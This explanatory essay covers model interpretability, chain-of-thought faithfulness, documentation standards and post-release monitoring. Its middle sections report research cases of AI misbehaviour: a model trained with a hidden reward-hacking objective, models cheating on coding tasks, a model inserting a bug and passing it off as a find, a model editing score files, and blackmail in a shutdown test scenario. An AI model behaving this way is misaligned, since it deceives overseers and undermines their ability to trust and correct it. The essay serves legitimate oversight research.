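Heat maps show which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one highlighting the parts that support the label "Siberian husky" and the other the parts that support "transverse flute". The two look almost the same. Testers can check a heat map by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If it hardly changes, the map does not show what the network learned.

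#### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler method for answering a specific question: change the input and run the model again. In the 1990s pneumonia project, researchers could in principle have switched the asthma entry for every patient and checked whether the neural network's prediction fell. Doing this for each of the 46 inputs and 14,199 patients would take about 650,000 runs, which is very little work for a modern computer.

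For small tables, readable models have less of an advantage because people can also learn about an opaque model by changing its inputs and running it again. These tests can reveal far more about an opaque model with 46 named inputs than Rudin's argument suggests. But they show only the effects of the changes that somebody tries, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as inputs are added.

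### Whether explanations help people

Explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes only if they make doctors more likely to reject wrong outputs than right ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors accept 90% of its right outputs and 90% of its wrong ones, or 72 right and 18 wrong. If persuasive explanations raise both rates to 95%, doctors accept 76 right outputs and 19 wrong ones. Their decisions may improve overall, even though they catch only one of the model's mistakes instead of two.

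The same explanation would do harm if the model were bad. If 60 of its 100 outputs were wrong, doctors would accept 57 of those 60 instead of 54. Researchers who test only a good model could therefore mistake persuasion for understanding. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to see a model's output with or without an explanation, and include a model with a known bias.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were more interested in how to use and act on a system's output than in how the system worked, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance. This suggests that a list of SHAP values may not be what clinicians need, but the interviews cannot show whether such a list improves decisions.

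Explanations are easier to justify as a tool for developers than for doctors. Rudin writes that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed an X-ray model's reliance on the word "portable" in the images. A developer who finds such a clue can test it by covering the word and running the model again, so the explanation only has to suggest where to look. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes has to take the explanation largely on trust.

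### The chain of thought as an explanation

Unlike a SHAP chart, a language model's chain of thought can help produce the answer, because it comes first and each new word depends partly on the words already written. It is also in ordinary language, so it looks like the explanation that other opaque models lack. But training a model to reach correct answers doesn't ensure that its chain of thought includes everything that influenced them.

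Testers can measure how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model switches to the hinted answer in 200. If repeating the questions without the hint produces 20 such switches by chance, the hint caused about 180. If the hint appears in the reasoning for only 90 of the 200, it is missing from at least half of the cases where it changed the answer.

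This kind of test can also use realistic influences. A bank could change only the name on a loan application and see whether the model's recommendation changed. If the recommendation consistently changed but the model's stated reasoning mentioned only income and debt, that reasoning would be misleading even if every statement in it was true.

Testers can also delete or alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the step may not have mattered, although the model might also have corrected for the change without writing the correction down. If the answer changes in the way the altered step implies, it probably depended at least partly on the written reasoning.

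The presence of something in a chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence than its absence. GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that its programming problem had not explicitly asked for, which was good evidence of contamination. Had it not mentioned the parameter, that would have been only weak evidence against contamination. Training can make such omissions even weaker evidence. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Finding an influence that the text omits requires changing the input and running the model again, or looking for the influence in the network's internal activity.

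## Examining the internals of large neural networks

A language model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, but every influence must pass through the network's internal activity. Researchers can record all of that activity as numbers, though it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neural networks are made of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't read a network just by listing its active neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

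Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can give each one its own pattern of activations:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so its activation alone gives little information about which one is present. A later layer can still distinguish them by multiplying the activations by each concept's pattern and adding up the results. This gives 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the other two, and the layer can discard negative values. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each is only 0.5.

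Superposition works best when few concepts are present at once, and it works better with more neurons. Two random patterns across 10,000 neurons are almost always within two degrees of a right angle, so they barely interfere, and the neurons can hold far more than 10,000 such patterns.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to undo superposition. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, a, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations:

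a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W₂ is the pattern for one feature. In a common version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ aᵢ

where the columns of W₂ have a fixed length of 1. The squared term is the reconstruction error, meaning whatever the features fail to reproduce. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and λ sets how much error it will accept in return. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

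A low loss doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. When A and B are both present in the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could use both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or one invented feature, "A and B", with the pattern (0.5, 0.87), for a penalty of λ. Both options rebuild the activations perfectly. If A and B often occur together, training will favour the invented feature, even if the network treats A and B as separate.

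In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than artificial ones, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

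### Following one answer through a network

Features show what a network represents at some point, but not how it gets from there to an answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a variant called a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input rather than rebuilding the layer's activations. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had 30 million features, of which typically only about a hundred are active at each token (a word or fragment of a word).

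With these features they draw an attribution graph, which traces how a model produced one output from one prompt. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

activation of the source × weight of the connection

and the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To make this sum exact, the team holds some parts of the model fixed, including its attention pattern, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

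In one example, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model correctly continued with "DAG". The graph shows these steps:

1. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for that word.
2. Those features activate others that promote a letter in a particular position: D first, A second and G third.
3. The letter features activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which raise the probability of that output.
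4. Features for being inside an acronym that already starts with N also raise it.

The word "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns too.

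These four steps are a person's summary of a much larger graph. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the less important parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

The transcoder might also reach the same output as the model through different intermediate steps. To check, the team changes a feature's strength inside the original model and sees whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If the example is right, suppressing the features for "Digital" should weaken the features that promote an initial D. Across the prompts they tested, the results generally matched the graphs' predictions, with some deviations.

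### How much of a model the graphs explain

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of a small 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, because much of it is easy to predict.

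When researchers build an attribution graph, they add the reconstruction error back in, so the output always matches the original model's. This match is not evidence that they understand the model, because the error appears in the graph as nodes with no arrows leading into them. If most of an answer came from those nodes, the graph would explain very little of it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The detailed examples they published come from that quarter. In its summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic said the analysis took a few hours of labour per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

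Analysing 1,000 prompts at three hours each would take 3,000 hours, and about 750 would still lack a satisfying explanation. A patient's medical record can run to thousands of words, so a hospital could not use this method to check a model's summaries one by one. It is better suited to investigating a few important or puzzling outputs. Better software and AI assistance should reduce the labour. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the graphs and released tools for making them, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

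### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers have also tested whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks, since a partial explanation can still be useful. They usually compare them with a linear probe, a logistic regression that takes a network's activations as inputs. To build a probe that detects harmful requests, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, record the network's activations for each, and fit the probe's weights.

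In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which need much less compute, at detecting harmful intent in requests that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse, even though a true feature for harmful intent should work on any kind of request. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

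Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders in settings where they expected them to have an advantage, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. Simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same team, reports that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. Any claim that a method for examining a model's internals works should therefore come with a serious attempt to get the same result with a simpler method.

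Autoencoders can still be useful despite these comparisons, especially when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has already thought to look for.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate.

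Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send the model messages. This is good evidence that access helps auditors, but it does not show how much of the success came from interpretability, because a team could also find clues by searching the training data. A better design would give some teams only the internals and others only the data. With only four teams, even a large difference could have been due to chance.

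The flaw may also have been easier to find than a natural one. Training a model on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic in its activations even when the model processes unrelated text. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave such an obvious trace.

### Words inside the model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presented the Jacobian lens, a less resource-intensive way to look inside a model. It lists the words that a model's activations at a given point make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

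For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. To build the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number at that layer would change the numbers at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. They average these effects over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J, a matrix averaged over many texts, and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final-layer numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging over many texts captures what an activation generally makes the model output, rather than its effect in one sentence.

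#### Evidence that the words matter

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new word in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, two of Anthropic's larger models, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

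Exchanging the animals worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. If the pattern for "spider" had just contained some of the pattern for "eight", both exchanges should have worked at the same layers.

The patterns the lens picks out never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but they have a large influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of various concepts into a part the lens could read, which accounted for 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the readable part with another item's, the new item was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder instead.

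Much of the model's routine processing does not depend on these patterns. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could likewise become so well practised that the lens would miss it.

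The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. It lists words without showing how they relate, so "user", "deceive" and "model" could mean that the user is deceiving the model or the reverse. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense to the researchers.

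#### Replications

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he accepts that models store intermediate steps in a form that the lens can partly read. His team reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. For questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, so that experiment could not confirm the order of the steps. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and says the other failures could be due to the weaker model or to mistakes by his team.

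An informal test, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, was more negative. At all 11 layers tested, the lens did worse than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step directly to its intermediate activations. The small number of texts used to build the lens (at most 150) probably doesn't explain the failure, because Nanda's team used only 25. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how their results depend on model size.

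#### Results on models with planted flaws

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the model that had it.

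The result is striking, but the test was not blind, because the researchers knew the objective and counted two words that fitted it. An auditor who did not know the objective would have seen those words among more prominent ones such as "assistant" and "chat". Nanda was impressed that the lens could reveal such an unexpected clue, but he notes that training a flaw into a model may make it represent the flaw's topic all the time.

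A second model with a planted flaw gives some support to this worry. Researchers trained it on documents about cheating in programming tasks, and then on programming tasks where it learned to cheat. When it received ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". Many of these words already appeared after the training on documents, before the model had practised any cheating. They may therefore partly reflect the content of the documents rather than an intention to deceive.

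Tests with automated auditors are closer to practical use. Nanda reads Gurnee and colleagues' results as showing that an AI agent using the lens did moderately better than one using sparse autoencoders, but that the lens was much worse at finding some problems, including cheating on tasks. The researchers also lacked a fully reliable answer key, because they had used another interpretability method to help decide what was wrong in each case.

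### Internal analysis and release decisions

Developers could use these methods to decide whether a model is safe to release. So far, the published examples mostly help explain behaviour that other tests had already found.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the testing report published with the model in 2025, describes a case in which an automated auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up good news about interpretability instead. When Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens, it showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results. This suggests that the model had treated them as an attack, an explanation Nanda says he would not have thought of himself. It would not excuse the invented news, but the developer would need a different remedy than if the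 model had been protecting Anthropic, as a reader might otherwise conclude.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined incidents from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system. The records of the model's actions were enough to reveal both incidents. The lens added evidence that the model represented what it was doing as fake, which makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation.

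Internal analysis would matter more to a release decision if it revealed a danger that ordinary tests had missed. The closest example is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant and reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (7%).

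A developer that looked only at behaviour would have recorded no failures. But the 7% figure does not estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use, because the runs used only six versions of one artificial scenario. Nanda also objects that suppressing a pattern may mainly stop the model from writing words like "fake", and what it writes then affects what it does. Gurnee and colleagues could check this by banning the same words from the model's output while leaving its internals alone. If blackmail rose just as much, the original result would be weak evidence about what the model had recognised internally.

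No developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of something it found inside a model. Such findings may have influenced decisions privately, perhaps as one factor among several. But published cases do not yet show that internal analysis can stop a release when a model's behaviour looks acceptable.

### Forecasts for the field

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nanda argued soon afterwards that interpretability would not reliably find deception. He expected the methods to remain too incomplete to show that nothing was hidden, and recommended using them alongside other safeguards.

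Both could be right, because a method might detect most problems and still miss deception. Investigators need only one good clue to find a problem, but to rule out deception they must show that no plan to deceive exists anywhere in the network, including in the parts the method cannot read.

Progress since 2025 gives Amodei's side some support. An attribution graph took hours of work for one short prompt. A finished Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, and it produces words that anyone can read. Nanda's team built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour, although they did not check it thoroughly. Nanda now expects the lens to be moderately useful in auditing Google's models.

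But reliable detection also requires few false alarms, and Nanda expects the lens to produce many. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a tool catches 90% of deceptive conversations but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags are deceptive. Investigators could still use such a tool on a few suspicious incidents, where deception is much more likely.

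The evidence so far supports Nanda's view on deception. It also gives little reason to expect reliable detection of most problems by 2027, because nobody has demonstrated it even for a varied set of planted flaws. The best evidence for Amodei's goal would be a blind trial on dozens of models, some without flaws and some with flaws, including ones that arose in ordinary training. Auditors with access to the internals would have to find clearly more flaws than auditors who had only the models' behaviour and training data, without raising many more false alarms.

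## What is written down about models and their data

Few people who rely on a model can examine its internals or run large tests on it. Most depend on what its makers have written down, which may be a paragraph on a download page or a long technical report.

### The main forms

The best-known documentation standards date from 2018 to 2021, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025). They include model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues published in 2021. AI companies have since added system cards, and medical researchers have their own guideline, TRIPOD+AI.

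| Form | Subject | Questions it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Who collected the data, how and why? What did they remove or relabel? Which uses would be unsuitable? |
| Model card | A trained model | What is it for? Which data did its makers use to train and test it? Does it work equally well for different groups of people? |
| System card | An AI company's model and the safeguards around it | What dangerous tasks can it do? How often did it misbehave in tests? What has the company done about it? |
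| TRIPOD+AI | A study of a clinical prediction model | Who were the patients? How did the researchers define the outcome and handle missing data? What exactly is the final model? |

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist from 2024. It replaced TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline that dealt mainly with regression models. The new checklist covers what researchers should report rather than how well a model should perform, so a paper could satisfy every item and still describe a bad model.

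System cards have no standard format, and a company can drop a topic from one card to the next. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI. The company's card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and software detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. On misuse, the card for its later model o3 mentioned little more than that the model can refuse to generate an image if the request may break OpenAI's rules.

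### What a reader can check

IBM's report to the index includes the results of a safety test on its Granite language model. The model scored 0.81 for leakage of personal information, on a scale where higher is better.

An outsider could check this number. IBM publishes the model's weights, and it was the only one of the 13 companies in the index to release the code and prompts needed to rerun its risk tests. But a hospital could not learn from the entry how often the model would reveal a patient's details in ordinary use, or whether the test prompts had been in the training data. The score is for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship model.

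Documentation can inform users, let others repeat a test, or establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. An entry that does one of these well may do little for the others. IBM's score and code are very useful to someone repeating the test, but much less useful to a hospital choosing a model.

Some model cards carry a warning that the model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". This helps establish responsibility, because a hospital that used the model for diagnosis could not claim it was never warned. But doctors can't learn from the warning which patients the model gets wrong, and it contains nothing to test. Developers have an interest in writing such warnings. All 13 companies in the index publish their terms of use, which, as Wan and colleagues note, can help a developer defend itself in court.

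### How complete the records are

#### Model cards

Developers share models on a website called Hugging Face, which encourages them to add a card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them (43%). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the missing cards matter less than their number suggests. The bigger problem is what the existing cards leave out:

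| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

An earlier, smaller study, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), found no significant difference between popular and less popular models on Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues' result is more convincing because their sample was much larger, but even among the most downloaded models, most cards had no section on limitations.

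Liang and colleagues identified sections by searching for keywords, so they could have missed test results under another heading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 cards from the same site and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. The results may differ partly because many cards quote a score without a section explaining how the developer obtained it. The newer sample is also small, and documentation may have improved since the earlier study. Even so, only about 60% of these cards covered unsuitable uses of the model, and about 20% covered interpretability.

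Datasets were documented even less often than models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 40% of models on Hugging Face in July 2022 had a documentation card with any content, but only 28% of datasets did.

#### Clinical models

Yang and colleagues reviewed 579 clinical models. The TRIPOD reporting guideline came out in January 2015, about halfway through the period they covered, so their review allows a rough test of whether a reporting guideline works.

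| Reported in the paper | 2009–2014 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that define the outcome | 16% | 18% |
| Codes that define the predictors | 10% | 10% |
| How the researchers handled missing data | 45% | 50% |
| The complete final model (regression only) | 53% | 49% |

The codes are the exact entries in a patient's record that count as, for example, sepsis. Without the codes, another team may accidentally test the model on a different outcome. The choice of definition can change the AUROC considerably, as it did for Epic's second sepsis model.

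Reporting hardly improved after TRIPOD appeared. Researchers had probably finished some of the 2015 papers before they could read it, so the comparison is a little unfair, and nobody knows how reporting would have changed without it. The review also stops in 2019, so it cannot show whether TRIPOD+AI has worked better. TRIPOD+AI gives much more help with neural networks, but a lack of guidance doesn't explain why half of the regression papers left out part of the model. Journals could make more difference by refusing to publish a paper until it includes the missing items.

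#### AI companies

Wan and colleagues' index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes in the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only 9 are unchanged. The set of companies also changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, but in 2025 only 7 of the 13 did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Those six companies scored about half as much on average as the other seven, partly because a company can include unpublished facts in its own report.

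However, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower in 2025. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, and Meta's score roughly halved. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had given the year before. OpenAI no longer named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. These missing disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the average score, because they don't depend on how the index works.

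Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. For anyone who wants to validate a model, this lack of reproducibility is the most important gap. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so buyers have very little help in judging whether contamination has inflated the scores.

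### Why training data are hard to document

Companies scored worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it. They earned 15% of the available points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none.

One reason is the scale of the data. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, checking the licence of one document a minute without a break would take about 2,300 years. Developers therefore have to describe whole collections, and they may know little about what is in them. BookCorpus, a collection of books, was commonly used to train early language models. *The State of Documentation Practices* reports that researchers who later wrote a datasheet for it found copyright problems, duplicates and biases that its documentation had not mentioned.

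Copyright also gives companies a reason not to examine their training data too closely, or at least not to publish what they find. Several are defending lawsuits over that data, and a detailed list of the books in it could become evidence against them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google added that revealing its data sources could help attackers plant harmful text in them. That risk is real, but it is a better reason to withhold an exact list of sources than to withhold the mix of languages. IBM earned every point for its data and computing resources, so full disclosure of these is possible. It may be easier for IBM because it sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask whether a model was trained on pirated material.

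Synthetic data, or text generated by another model, make the record harder to complete. Suppose a company trains a model on answers from a competitor's model. If the competitor's training data included benchmark questions, the new model could learn the answers even though the company never collected the benchmark. To trace the problem, the company would need the competitor's records, which are probably secret.

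Developers can publish a model's weights without fully documenting its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. However, Mozilla credits a Swiss public consortium with releasing its model's data and training code.

#### The EU's public summary

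The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what it must contain:

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Very little, because the rights holders already know about the deal |
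| Other private datasets | Their names if these are already public, and otherwise a general description |
| Websites | The crawlers used, the collection period, the kinds of content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| The developer's own users | Minimal information |
| Other AI models | The names of general-purpose models on the market, or a description of any others |

Smaller companies can list fewer domains. All developers must also give the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, by choosing from three very broad ranges. They must explain how they dealt with copyright restrictions and illegal content. They don't have to list individual works or say how much of each source they used.

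The summary is mainly for people with legal rights over the data. A large newspaper will probably find its domain on the list, but the owner of a small website may not, because developers can leave out 90% of domains. The European Commission only recommends that developers answer questions about the unlisted domains.

A summary of training data is much less useful for validation. If it lists a code-sharing website, that would not show whether the model had seen the solutions to SWE-bench Verified. Someone would have to search the training data for those solutions, which outsiders usually cannot do.

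The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries and had found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models by then. January was too early to judge the policy, because the EU could not begin enforcing the requirement until August 2026, and models released before it took effect have until August 2027. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines may well lead to more summaries, but the EU will not check them against the training data work by work.

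### Whether more documentation makes models safer

Documentation can prevent harm only if it is accurate and changes what somebody does. Liang and colleagues tested whether it changes behaviour by writing model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models, and found that the cards moderately increased downloads. This suggests that people notice model cards, but not that they choose better models because of them, since a detailed card could also make a weak model look more trustworthy.

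Epic's first sepsis model shows how documentation can fall short. The model did much worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported. Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis, so its figures could be correct and still mislead a hospital that cared about the clinical definition. Prominent warnings about the definition and the model's use of antibiotic orders would have given a careful buyer good reasons for doubt. But Michigan could not have learned from any Epic document how the model would perform there.

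Independent researchers accurately reported the poor performance of Epic's model from 2021 onwards, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Some may have had good reasons, since its performance varied widely between hospitals, and others may have lacked the staff to switch. The published results may have encouraged Epic to improve the second version, though there is no direct evidence of this. Since those results did not lead these organisations to replace the model, a longer model card would probably not have done so either.

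The amount of documentation matters less for safety than whether the record lets someone run a test and whether anyone has to act on the result. Liang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to write each model card. At that rate, writing cards for the 42,859 models without one would take nearly 29,000 hours, mostly for models that hardly anyone downloads. That time would be better spent on models already in high-stakes use, publishing the codes that define their outcomes and the code that reproduces their test results.

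## Who checks models, and how they are checked after release

Even a well-documented model needs someone to test it, and one test isn't enough. A test covers only one version of the model, used on one group of people at one time, and all of these can change after release.

### Why a validated model needs checking again

#### Drift

Drift is distribution shift over time in the same place. A hospital might buy new scanners, start giving antibiotics earlier or take over a neighbouring hospital's cancer patients. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek article about research at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, explains that such changes don't necessarily make a model wrong, but they are a reason to check it.

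*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, one generation of devices or one group of patients. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases at each of 20 hospitals of equal size, and then a new scanner at one hospital cuts the rate there to 40%. The rate for the whole network falls only to 78%, a drop that looks like chance.

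Some signs of trouble appear much sooner than others. A hospital with 20 alerts a day gets about 140 a week, and the weekly total would usually vary by chance between about 115 and 165. If a laboratory changed the units for a blood test and the total jumped to 250, staff could tell within a week that something was wrong. But a steady number of alerts doesn't show that the alerts are still correct. To check that, staff need to know what happened to the patients, which can take months or years. There is also little agreement on how best to monitor a model. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific methods as sparse and mixed.

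#### Updates

Most AI medical devices do not learn from new data after approval, according to Farhad Abtahi, one of the Karolinska researchers. The maker has to retrain and validate the model to improve it.

An update can raise a model's average score and still introduce new mistakes. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 85%, the new version catches 850 of 1,000 cases instead of 800. It might catch 100 cases that the old version missed but miss 50 that the old version caught. Those 50 could all come from one group of patients. Testers can find these new mistakes by running both versions on the same cases and reviewing those where the results differ.

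Hospitals can also change a model's behaviour without altering the model itself. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new data feeds, new devices and redesigned workflows as reasons to reassess a model, along with new model versions and changes in the patients. It also recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the version they are running. This record matters most for language models that run on the supplier's computers, because the supplier can replace the model without the hospital installing anything.

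#### Feedback from the model's own use

A model that helps doctors prevent an illness changes the records people use to check the model. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model flags 60 of them, along with 240 patients who would never have developed it. Doctors treat all 300, which prevents 30 of the 60 cases.

| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
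|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 | 30 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent false alarms | 240 | 270 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |

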